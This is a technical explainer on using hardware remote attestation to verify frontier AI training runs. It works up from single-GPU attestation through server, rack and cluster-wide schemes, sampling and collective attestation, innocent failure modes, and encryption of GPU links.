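# Attesting a frontier AI training run: from one GPU to a whole cluster

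## What attesting one GPU proves, and what a training run adds

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a statement that a distant party can check. The statement covers the chip's identity, the firmware it has loaded and its security settings. Businesses that rent computers from a cloud provider use attestation to check, before they send a machine anything secret, that it is the one they ordered and that nobody has altered its software. People who work on AI governance think a company or a state could also use it to show others how it trained an AI model without revealing the model, the data or the code.

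The prover operates the chips and makes a claim about the training run. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a customer or the other side of a treaty, checks the claim rather than simply trusting the prover. The verifier works from evidence, which is a signed report from a device giving its identity, firmware and configuration.

Public demonstrations of attestation for AI governance have mostly covered one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI) or one server. A frontier training run, which produces a model near the limit of what is currently possible, uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of GPUs for months. We start with a single GPU because attesting a cluster builds on reports from individual GPUs.

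### One GPU and its host, step by step

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, brought confidential computing to commercial GPUs. Confidential computing uses hardware that isolates a running workload from the machine's operator and can attest to that isolation. NVIDIA has published few details of its version, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents, talks and experiments on the one open-source part of the driver.

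At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. The fused key and the hardware around it form the root of trust, which every later signature from the device depends on. All the later steps assume that the key has not leaked and that NVIDIA certifies only real GPUs.

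When the GPU starts, it first runs code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. This code loads the next piece of firmware and runs it only if its signature is valid, and each piece then checks the next in the same way. The GPU also measures components as it starts by computing a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. It derives a second key, the attestation key, from some of the early measurements and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it.

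A verifier needs a report of the GPU's actual state, because signed firmware alone is not enough. Firmware with a genuine NVIDIA signature can still have a known vulnerability, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it since signing it. Anyone who administers the host machine can also change the GPU's confidential-computing settings.

The GPU takes its instructions from a CPU, and NVIDIA's confidential mode works only alongside a CPU with confidential computing of its own. That CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host system cannot read or alter. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's works. An Intel module hashes the virtual machine's components when it is created. On request, the CPU puts these hashes into a report, along with a field that software inside the virtual machine can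 fill. A separate Intel component then checks and signs the report. A verifier can examine the evidence from the CPU and the GPU together. In the Blackwell set-up that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the GPU releases its session keys only after both sets of evidence have passed.

To request evidence, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in the report it signs. The verifier rejects any report without that number, because it may be an old copy recorded before somebody changed the firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) adds another safeguard on the host side. Its virtual machine generates a new key pair each time it boots and puts the public key in its report. The verifier ties its encrypted connection to that key, which confirms that it is connected to the attested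 virtual machine and not to another computer that has obtained a valid report.

The verifier checks a chain of five certificates before it examines the GPU's report. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its fused key, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. It then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature.

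Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements that NVIDIA publishes in signed files for each version of the driver and firmware. One mismatch is enough to conclude that the GPU is not in an expected state.

The host's software is harder to judge, because NVIDIA can publish the right hashes for its own firmware but not for a training program that an AI company wrote last week. Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get an identical file, and so an identical hash. Without these, a verifier learns that the machine runs some fixed software, but not which software. Frontier developers tend to keep their training code secret, so the reference value would have to come from someone whom the verifier trusts and the developer allows to see the code.

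If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. A failure shows as a specific fault: an invalid signature, a revoked certificate, a wrong nonce, or a hash that matches no reference value. For the newer Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a company service that checks GPU and CPU evidence as one bundle. The virtual machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after this check.

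### What the verdict covers

A positive verdict means that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a valid certificate, that it runs approved firmware, and that confidential mode is on. Confidential mode hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host's operator. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host controls an H100, on one GPU with the mode off and on another with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value, compared with 0.02% with it on, when almost all the others read as zero. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 fields that are still readable are for.

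The verdict does not show what the GPU was used for, because the measurements are hashes of firmware and settings, which are the same whether the chip trains a model, answers a chatbot's users or sits idle. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a report from March 1 is not evidence about April. And one GPU's report contains nothing about the other chips that worked on the same job.

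Evidence from the host proves a little more, since the hash of a virtual machine can identify the training program that the machine loaded. But Trask and colleagues point out that if the owner leaves remote login open, an administrator can log in and change the code after the signed hash has been sent.

Another limitation is that engineers designed this technology to protect cloud customers, not to check a developer's claims about its own training run. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the adversary is a cloud administrator or an intruder who controls the host, and the checking software runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. In a frontier training run, the developer is the prover, and it may also own the building, run the host and write the software inside the virtual machine. An outsider can't rely on a check that runs inside a machine the prover controls, and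 must instead receive the evidence and examine it elsewhere. The threat model also excludes attackers who open the GPU's package and probe the chip, on the ground that this is highly impractical, but a prover who keeps the chips for years has more opportunity to do this than a cloud technician.

### Four demonstrations for AI governance

Mithril Security's *AICert* is open-source software that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset) and returns a certificate for the result. The startup opened the code repository in July 2023 and presented a proof of concept a year later with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. AICert rents one virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud, by default one with an A100 GPU. Its root of trust is the machine's virtual Trusted Platform Module, a security component that Azure provides and that stores hashes in registers.

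In Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the registers first receive hashes of the boot software, then a hash of the inputs and, after fine-tuning, a hash of the resulting weights. AICert then requests a signed copy of all the registers from the cloud provider. The worked example fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The program has no outside connection during fine-tuning, so it cannot fetch a different model or dataset.

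The attested claim is that particular weights were produced from particular code and data. This is an early form of workload certificate, a signed record of a computation's code, data and results. It includes more information about the computation than any GPU's report does. But the GPU, an A100, contributed no evidence because it predates the Hopper generation and has no confidential mode.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) suggests that a verifier could use such a certificate to confirm that the fine-tuning kept to the expected compute, used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor. Mithril Security's documentation more cautiously and accurately states that AICert can certify only that a piece of code ran on some data. Somebody still has to inspect the code and the data, because even a poisoned dataset has a valid hash. The scheme also requires trust in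 Azure, and no third party had audited the software at the time of the proof of concept.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype that includes the GPU's own evidence. It runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. It hashes an operation's inputs and outputs, adds the GPU's attestation token, and has the host CPU's attestation system sign them together. The operations they define include pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), fine-tuning and evaluation.

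Training data can be too large for protected memory. The Pile, a well-known dataset, takes up over 800 gigabytes, so the program has to read records in random order from a disk that the prover could tamper with. The prototype hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't affect the result. The overhead stayed under 11% for common operations. A formal analysis found no flaw in the protocol under its stated assumptions, which exclude physical attacks such as swapping one GPU for another.

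The other two demonstrations, both from 2026, concern the evaluation of finished models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit research institute, which used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute, which used its own prompts. The attested claim was that only the agreed software stack handled both sides' secrets. This was a real advance on a 2024 forerunner by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, which used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

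The pilot's trust arrangements matter for training too. Trask and colleagues disclose that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, although the design calls for each participant to check the evidence itself, without a central service. Google also owned the model and ran the hardware. AVERI accepted that some of the model's code stayed closed to inspection, and outsiders could not rebuild the guest operating system because its build uses private signing keys. These arrangements were good enough for a test that both sides wanted to succeed, but a verifier who suspected Google of cheating could not have relied on them.

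The fourth demonstration used more hardware. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on Tinfoil's confidential-computing platform. GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, ran on eight H200 GPUs while the auditors' software recorded its internal activations. The attested claim was that the agreed evaluation ran on the agreed weights.

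Confidential computing slowed the job by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use. Most of the slowdown occurred because the inspection tool made the CPU issue every operation separately over an encrypted link. This account comes from the vendor, and the figures are for running a model, so they are a poor guide to how much confidential computing would slow training.

| Demonstration | Devices | Claim attested | Who operated the hardware |
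|---|---|---|---|
| AICert, Mithril Security | One virtual machine with an A100; evidence from the host only | These weights came from this code and data (fine-tuning) | Microsoft Azure |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX host with an H100 | Properties of datasets, training and evaluation | Academic prototype, no outside prover |
| Trask and colleagues | Intel TDX host with one H100 | The agreed software handled both sides' secrets | Google Cloud |
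| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | The agreed evaluation ran on the agreed weights | Tinfoil's platform |

The eight H200s show that confidential mode is no longer limited to a single GPU, as several papers have reported. Gu and colleagues noted in 2025 that multi-GPU support for confidential mode was switched off in the Hopper release they studied. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a prototype for safety benchmarks on Amazon's enclaves without GPUs, mentioned the same limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated it in April 2026 and concluded that the technology suited single-GPU tasks better than full frontier runs. NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers. The conclusion still holds, because eight GPUs are a very small part of a cluster. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that current work focuses more on running models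 than on training them, and that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial.

### The size of a frontier run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes large-scale use of AI compute to mean using thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The biggest clusters are well above that minimum. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, for example, would fill 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, or about 1,389 racks with 72 each. Pour Demain's test used eight GPUs, and the Google pilot used one.

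At 64 measurements per GPU, one round of evidence from the whole cluster holds 6.4 million hashes. A computer can easily compare that many. The run's duration is a bigger obstacle than the volume of evidence. Ninety days on 100,000 GPUs come to nine million GPU-days, but a startup report describes each GPU only at the start of its 90 days. During the run, the operator replaces broken parts, restarts machines and moves them between jobs.

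Training at this size also depends on constant traffic between the chips. Scale-up links such as NVLink connect the GPUs within a server or rack at very high speed, and scale-out links such as InfiniBand or Ethernet connect the servers and racks to each other. A single GPU's attestation report does not establish which machines received this traffic.

### Five claims in one

A developer who says "we attested this training run" could mean any of five things, and evidence for one may do nothing to prove the next.

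1. Every chip is genuine and correctly configured. The procedure for a single GPU settles this for each chip that answers, provided that the root of trust holds.

2. The chips are bound together. Binding is proof that the devices that gave evidence are the ones connected to each other and doing the work. Without it, a prover could keep a hall full of genuine GPUs that answer every nonce on time, and train the model on other machines.

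3. They ran the stated training. A cluster of genuine, connected GPUs might spend the three months serving customers or training a different model. The verifier needs something like AICert's certificate, but for a job that runs on thousands of machines at once.

4. The compute adds up to the stated total. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a rule might, for instance, cap the number of operations that go into a model. A prover could run exactly the training it described and still understate how long it lasted, or leave failed attempts out of the sum. The parties also need a stated rule for which operations count towards one model's development.

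5. Nothing is missing from the record. This property is called completeness, and it covers chips, periods and computations alike. A developer could attest one phase of training flawlessly and carry out an earlier phase of the same model in a data centre that it never mentioned.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of compute. A prover's signed evidence can support what the prover has declared, but it is far weaker at revealing what the prover has left out, because a GPU missing from the verifier's list sends no report and so fails no check. They therefore split the search for undeclared use into two tasks, accounting for everything the known data centres did and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. For both tasks, they look beyond the chips' own security features to network taps, power sensors, whistleblower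 programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

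## Collecting and combining evidence from thousands of chips

A prover could do most of the work of showing that every chip in a cluster is genuine and correctly configured by repeating the single-GPU check 100,000 times. But GPUs also depend on CPUs, switches and network cards, any of which can run altered firmware, so the verifier needs evidence from them too. Somebody then has to appraise all the evidence and combine the findings into a composite attestation, which is one result that covers several devices, each with its own evidence.

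### From one GPU to a server

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has published a general architecture for attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It defines a composite device as one whose trustworthiness depends on all its parts. Its example is a large router with several slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, but only the main slot, the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier. The lead attester collects the other slots' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router and sends everything to the verifier. Several routers can form a larger composite device in the same way. An AI cluster is similarly nested, with GPUs inside servers and servers inside racks.

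For a single server, composite attestation already works. Intel (2026) describes how its attestation service, Trust Authority, handles a server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs:

1. Client software on the server obtains a nonce. It requests evidence from the CPU's confidential virtual machine and, through NVIDIA's driver, from each GPU.
2. The client sends this evidence to Intel in one request, which can cover up to eight GPUs.
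3. Intel appraises the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. NVIDIA compares the GPUs' evidence with its reference values and returns a signed token, which is a short file of results.
5. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and puts the token inside its own, next to the CPU's results.

The final token has one field for the overall result, true or false, and a separate entry for each GPU. Each entry lists the GPU's identifier, model, driver version, firmware version and the outcome of each check, so a reader can see which GPU failed and why. Both GPUs in Intel's example sign the same nonce. One nonce is enough to show that all the reports are new, because each GPU signs with its own key.

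GPUs in one server exchange data through NVLink switches, and a switch with altered firmware could copy that data or send it elsewhere. NVIDIA's service has accepted evidence from switches and from groups of GPUs since August 2024, though the feature was in early access until that October, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for H100 and H200 servers brings eight GPUs and four switches into one confidential virtual machine, and attestation then measures the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs.

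Anyone who accepts Intel's token trusts Intel and NVIDIA to have appraised the evidence honestly. Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport, which border guards accept because an authority checked the citizen's papers before issuing it. In the alternative, which they compare to an employer's background check, the party that needs the answer receives the raw evidence and forwards it to an appraiser it trusts. A government that distrusted American chip companies would want the raw evidence, so that it could do the appraisal on its own computers and keep the evidence for later. It would still need NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values.

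### Racks, switches and network cards

The rack is the natural unit in newer systems. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. At eight GPUs per request, a verifier would need nine requests for the GPUs alone, and no single result would cover the whole rack.

Other parts of a rack can produce evidence. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, a switch tray connects the GPUs to each other. NVIDIA publishes reference values for the tray's switches, its management controller, a programmable chip and the CPU's boot firmware, each with its own root of trust. The management controller, a small computer separate from the main CPU, requests the measurements. The tray's CPU also has a Trusted Platform Module, which NVIDIA uses to sign hashes of the boot firmware, drivers and security settings.

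Network cards carry the data that leaves a server. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. A ConnectX-8's evidence includes its firmware version, a hash of the firmware and a hash of its configuration. As with a GPU, this evidence doesn't show what the device was used for. The verifier compares the measurements with a manifest of reference values. Signatures are optional in the manifest format in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but a verifier should accept only signed manifests, because anybody can edit an unsigned one.

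This still leaves the verifier with many separate reports. NVIDIA presents Vera Rubin as the first system whose confidential computing covers an entire rack. In June 2026, two NVIDIA engineers gave a talk on the challenge of attesting its GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system" (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). In their abstract, they report inconsistent implementations of attestation across products and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Engineers also have to bind separate components into one subsystem, so that an attacker cannot relay another device's answers or substitute a different device. The abstract gives no timings or test results, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well rack-level attestation works.

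A confidential virtual machine on one of the CPUs could act as the rack's lead attester. In the simplest arrangement in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), the lead relays every signed report unchanged. It can lose or withhold a report, but it cannot forge one, because it does not have the other devices' keys. In another, the lead appraises the reports and passes on only the results. This reduces the amount of data sent, but a compromised lead could then approve a chip that had failed, so the verifier also needs evidence about the lead's checking software.

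Someone must also check the arrangement of the parts. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a car whose wheels each attest separately, and point out that nobody should trust a car with only three wheels. Likewise, a rack with 71 good GPUs fails the check if the prover declared 72. Their draft does not specify how to bind the components' evidence together, and no finished standard does either. In August 2026, Richardson and colleagues replaced the draft with a notice that the work had moved to a wiki.

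### The whole cluster

A verifier can extend the same procedure to 100,000 GPUs, starting with a list of every device in the declared cluster. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices and trust only those, instead of trusting everything a manufacturer vouches for. This suits a declared cluster because a genuine GPU from another building would fail the check.

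Next, the verifier sends out a nonce and sets a deadline. Richardson and colleagues warn that nonces can conflict when several parties appraise evidence, for instance if the outside verifier, a rack's lead and a company's service each issue one. The verifier could avoid this by issuing a single nonce for the whole cluster and hashing it with each device's identifier to get a different nonce for each. It can recompute these nonces when the reports arrive. The servers then collect the evidence, the racks' leads relay it, and the verifier or a service it trusts appraises each item.

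If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses servers with eight GPUs and four switches each, and has one network card per GPU, it also has 100,000 network cards, 50,000 switches and 12,500 confidential virtual machines. That makes 262,500 sources of evidence. Intel's limit of eight GPUs per request means each round needs 12,500 requests. If each request took two seconds, a round would take almost seven hours in sequence, or about four minutes with a hundred requests running in parallel.

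A single true or false would be useless as the result for a whole cluster. Suppose one GPU in 1,000 fails on any given day for an innocent reason, such as an unfinished update. A server with eight GPUs still passes 99% of the time, and a rack with 72 passes 93%. But in a cluster of 100,000, about 100 GPUs fail every day, so the chance that the whole cluster passes is practically zero. A useful result gives the number of devices the verifier expected and the number that passed, then lists each failure with its cause.

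NVIDIA already sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that checks whether drivers, firmware and settings are consistent across a whole fleet of GPUs and monitors temperature and faults. According to Converge Digest, it validates each GPU's firmware through the same Remote Attestation Service that Intel uses. NVIDIA designed it to help operators find faulty or misconfigured GPUs. An outside verifier shouldn't accept the operator's dashboard as evidence, but could ask for the signed reports behind it.

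### Three ways to handle 100,000 reports

**Every report should be kept.** If a GPU's report and certificates take up 10 kB, one round of evidence from 100,000 GPUs comes to 1 GB, or 2.6 GB if the CPUs, switches and network cards also produce 10 kB each. The 10 kB figure is a reasonable guess, because 64 hashes of 64 bytes already take up about 4 kB. A 10-gigabit network link can carry 1 GB in less than a second. Hourly reports from every GPU for 90 days would come to about 2.2 TB, which fits on one hard disk.

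Checking the reports also takes little compute. With five certificates and one report per GPU, the verifier has 600,000 signatures to check. If each check took a millisecond, one processor core would finish in ten minutes.

This design requires the least trust, because the verifier relies on the chip-maker's root of trust and reference values but not on anyone in between. It can identify every failing GPU, and it can recheck old reports if NVIDIA later finds a flaw in a firmware version. The drawback is that the archive lists every chip in the cluster with its exact firmware version, which a spy could use to find machines with known vulnerabilities.

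**The prover can commit to all the reports and open a random sample.** A prover who won't hand over the inventory can do this with a hash tree. It hashes each report, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The root changes if anybody alters even one report. The prover sends the root to the verifier, who only then picks GPUs at random from the agreed list. For each GPU picked, the prover reveals the report and the 17 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. These hashes add about half a kilobyte.

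If a share p of the reports is bad, a random sample of n reports misses all the bad ones with probability (1 − p)^n. To find at least one with 99% probability, the verifier needs n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p). When 1% of reports are bad, n is about 460, and when 0.1% are bad, it is about 4,600.

| Bad reports out of 100,000 | Reports to open for a 99% chance of finding one | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 460 | 5 MB |
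| 100 | About 4,600 | 49 MB |
| 10 | About 37,000 | 390 MB |
| 1 | 99,000 | 1 GB |

The last two rows account for the verifier never opening the same report twice, which matters once the sample is a large part of the cluster.

Sampling can rule out large-scale cheating, but it is bad at finding a few altered chips. Missing ten altered GPUs may be acceptable for a claim about total compute, since they are only 0.01% of the cluster. A single compromised lead attester could do much more damage, so the verifier should check every lead and sample only the GPUs.

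The verifier must also sample individual GPUs rather than whole servers. Intel's workflow handles eight GPUs at a time, but checking 58 complete servers is weaker than checking 464 individually chosen GPUs, because a prover could put its 1,000 bad GPUs together in 125 servers. Only 1% of the servers would then be bad, and a sample of 58 would miss all of them 56% of the time.

Innocent failures make a sample harder to interpret. If one GPU in 1,000 is out of order at any time, a sample of 4,600 will include four or five of them on average, and the verifier has to find out why each one failed. Sampling also misses any failing GPU outside the sample. Since a computer can check all 100,000 reports in minutes, sampling is most useful when each check needs a person, such as an inspector who opens a server and compares the chip with its paperwork.

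In collective attestation, devices check each other or combine their signatures along the way, so the verifier receives one short message. The idea comes from research on networks of small, cheap devices such as sensors.

In *SEDA* (2015), Asokan, Brasser and colleagues presented what they believed was the first attestation scheme for large swarms of devices. The verifier sends a request to one device, and the request spreads from neighbour to neighbour, linking the devices into a tree. Each device checks the software of the devices directly below it, using keys it shares with them. It then adds up how many devices below it took part and how many passed, and sends both numbers upwards. The device at the top signs the totals, and the verifier accepts them only if both match the number of devices it expected.

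Asokan and colleagues used the speed of the cryptographic operations to estimate how long each device would need. On a 24 MHz Intel research platform, an ordinary device with five neighbours would take about 18 milliseconds, and the device at the top would take about 370. They also simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices arranged as trees, and the total time grew only logarithmically with the number of devices.

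SEDA assumes that attackers may change software but never tamper with hardware. This is a serious weakness if the prover owns the chips. In a tree where each GPU has four others below it, a GPU just under the top reports for about 25,000 GPUs. A prover who extracted that GPU's key could approve them all. SEDA's basic version reports only how many devices passed, but an extension adds the identifiers of those that failed.

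Asokan and colleagues also propose sampling, but to estimate how common failures are. In a swarm of 100,000 devices, they would test about 9%, or about 9,000, to learn the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. This is many more than the 460 needed to find one bad report at a 1% failure rate.

A year later, *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues) removed the need to trust the devices in between. Each device signs a description of its own software. Anyone, even a hostile router, can merge the signatures into one but cannot forge any of them. Devices with approved software all sign the same default message, so they add nothing to the length of the merged signature. A device with other software adds its public key and a hash of that software, so the verifier can identify the device and what it runs.

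In a simulation by Ambrosin and colleagues, attesting 1,000,000 devices took 2.5 seconds. Signing probably took up much of that time, since one signature takes 2.2 seconds on the slow embedded platform they modelled. A signature took 8 milliseconds on a small Amazon cloud server. If 1,000 out of 100,000 GPUs ran the same wrong firmware, their formula gives a message of about 32 kB instead of 1 GB. The verifier would first have to combine 100,000 public keys, which would take about 33 seconds on the same cloud server.

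NVIDIA's GPUs cannot use SANA as they are, because it needs a special type of signature and the GPUs sign with ECDSA, a standard scheme whose signatures do not merge in this way. A server's confidential virtual machine could appraise its own GPUs and sign the result with SANA's scheme, but the verifier would then have to trust the appraisal software. Both SEDA and SANA also require trusting the network's owner to install the keys and approve the software. In a frontier training run the owner may be the prover, so the chip-maker or the verifier would have to take over this role.

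| Design | Data for 100,000 GPUs | Whom to trust besides the chip-maker | Identifies a failing GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every report | 1 GB | Nobody | Yes |
| Hash tree with a random sample | 5 to 49 MB for 460 to 4,600 reports | Nobody, if the prover cannot predict the sample | Only if the sample includes it |
| SEDA | Two totals, a signature and certificates | The owner and every device in the tree | Only with an extension |
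| SANA | About 32 kB with 1,000 bad GPUs | The owner | Yes, and its software |

SEDA and SANA address slow network links, which data centres hardly have. Some of the SANA simulations used radio links of 250 kilobits per second, over which 1 GB would take about nine hours. More recent work on collective attestation, such as that of Wang, Sun and Yao, is still about embedded devices in cars, drones and industrial equipment. For a frontier cluster, the best default is to keep every report and build a hash tree over the archive, so that nobody can rewrite it later. If the prover refuses to disclose the archive, a random sample is the next best option.

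### Failures with innocent causes

Most failed checks in a large cluster will have nothing to do with cheating, so the verifier has to recognise the ordinary causes.

*Mixed firmware.* An operator cannot update 100,000 GPUs at once, so different parts of the cluster run different firmware versions. According to Saturn Cloud's glossary entry *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the same job can then succeed on one machine and fail on another. Every GPU may still pass attestation, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version. The mixture then shows only in the version fields of the results, and a verifier that wants a uniform cluster has to add its own rule. But the two switches in a GB200 switch tray share one set of reference values, so one may briefly fail attestation during an update, while their versions differ.

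*Missing reference values.* If NVIDIA's service has no reference values for a driver version, it cannot check the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines separate result fields for whether the service obtained the values and whether the measurements matched them, so a verifier can tell a missing file from a wrong hash. A developer with early access to new drivers is likely to have this kind of problem. NVIDIA marks the certificates for pre-release drivers as on hold. These drivers passed anyway until December 2024, but since then they have failed unless the client software requests an exception. The verifier should find out whether the prover's client requests one.

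If NVIDIA's service is slow or offline, Intel returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire before the client can try again. Intel can use a local program to appraise the GPUs instead, but that program still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. Updates could also interrupt the service during a training run. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how clients identify themselves, which made older client software incompatible.

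A verifier would also see a missing token if the prover were hiding a bad chip. Raw evidence helps distinguish a hidden bad chip from a service outage. If the prover collected the evidence on time with the verifier's nonce, someone can appraise it the next day, when the service is back.

*Revoked certificates.* If a certificate has been revoked, the token shows this in a status field, with a reason. How many GPUs fail depends on which certificate NVIDIA has revoked. Revoking the certificate for one GPU's fused key would make only that GPU fail. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a certificate for the GPU model higher up the chain. Revoking it would make every GPU of that model fail at once, which could mean the whole cluster.

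Certificates can also expire. In Intel's example, the GPUs' certificates are valid until 9999, but those for the reference values expire in late 2027. A verifier who revisits archived reports after that has to check whether the certificates were valid on the date of each report.

Until October 2024, NVIDIA's service sometimes returned a GPU's error under the wrong label, so software that looked for the failing GPU under its proper label would have found no entry.

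### Mixed and disaggregated clusters

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) raises the open question of how attestation would work in heterogeneous and disaggregated clusters. A heterogeneous cluster contains different kinds of chips. A disaggregated cluster has separate pools of processors and memory, which the operator combines over a network as each job requires.

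Current tools handle mixed chips awkwardly. NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V2* takes one GPU architecture per request, so a cluster with both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs needs separate requests. One version of Intel's client software stops with an error if a server contains any unsupported GPU. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud. Chips from another manufacturer require a different root of trust and reference values.

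Common formats would help, but they are unfinished. The IETF (2026) has a draft format for evidence about devices that an operator assigns to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's reference values for network cards follow another draft, and the company warns that the format may change. Still, a verifier can appraise each kind of chip separately and combine the results, so a mix of chips mostly just adds work.

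Disaggregation is the harder problem, because composite attestation depends on a lead attester that can give evidence about the layout. In Intel's trust model, the CPU's confidential virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU. Intel allows the GPU to be in a remote server, as long as the driver runs on that same server. But if the operator moves GPUs between jobs, earlier evidence about the layout may be wrong, so the verifier would need new evidence after every move.

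## Encrypting the links inside a server or rack

Valid attestation reports for every device in a cluster don't protect the data those devices exchange. During training, GPUs constantly send each other partial results. If somebody connected an unattested chip to the same wires, it could copy this traffic or insert its own data, and every attested GPU would still pass its check.

Authenticated encryption prevents this. Two GPUs share a secret key, which each uses to encrypt its messages and to attach a tag, a short code that only a key holder can compute. A device without the key cannot read the messages or alter them without the receiver detecting it. If only attested devices can obtain keys, an unattested device cannot take part in communication over the link.

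Cloud customers mostly want the secrecy that encryption provides, but a verifier cares more about the authentication tags. The prover already owns the model, so it gains little by spying on its own GPUs, but it might want hidden chips to do part of the work and feed their results to the attested ones. Encrypted links block the fastest route for this, but the training software could still send data out of the server another way.

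### Keys, messages and tags

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), describes how a CPU and a GPU agree on a key. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, opens a session with the GPU's firmware using SPDM, an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up secure connections. The two then carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each picks a secret number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its secret with the value it receives. Both arrive at the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the exchanged values.

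The driver therefore holds a copy of the key. This is safe for a cloud customer who controls the virtual machine. But if the prover controls the virtual machine, altered software inside it could take the key and impersonate one end of the link. A verifier can rely on the encryption only if it has also checked the virtual machine's software against reference values.

NVIDIA has explained less about the keys that GPUs share with each other. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* could find no public documentation of the feature. A verifier would need to know whether a GPU refuses to share a key with a device that has no valid certificate.

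Once two devices share a key, they protect each message with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and produces a tag:

1. The sender encrypts the message with the key and an initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. Identical messages therefore look different on the wire.
2. The sender computes a tag from the encrypted message and sends both.
3. The receiver computes the tag for itself. If the two tags differ, decryption fails with an error.
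4. Both sides move on to the next initialisation vector. The receiver keeps its own count, so an old message that somebody replays fails the check.

Two messages must never use the same key and initialisation vector, so the devices need a new key before the vectors run out. NVIDIA's software can usually replace keys automatically, but its August release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list two exceptions, the eight-GPU mode for Hopper and the single-GPU mode for Blackwell. On Hopper, running out of vectors crashes the application, and the operator has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. A full set of 96-bit vectors would outlast any training run, so the usable set is presumably much smaller. During a run that lasts months, the verifier also needs fresh evidence after each restart.

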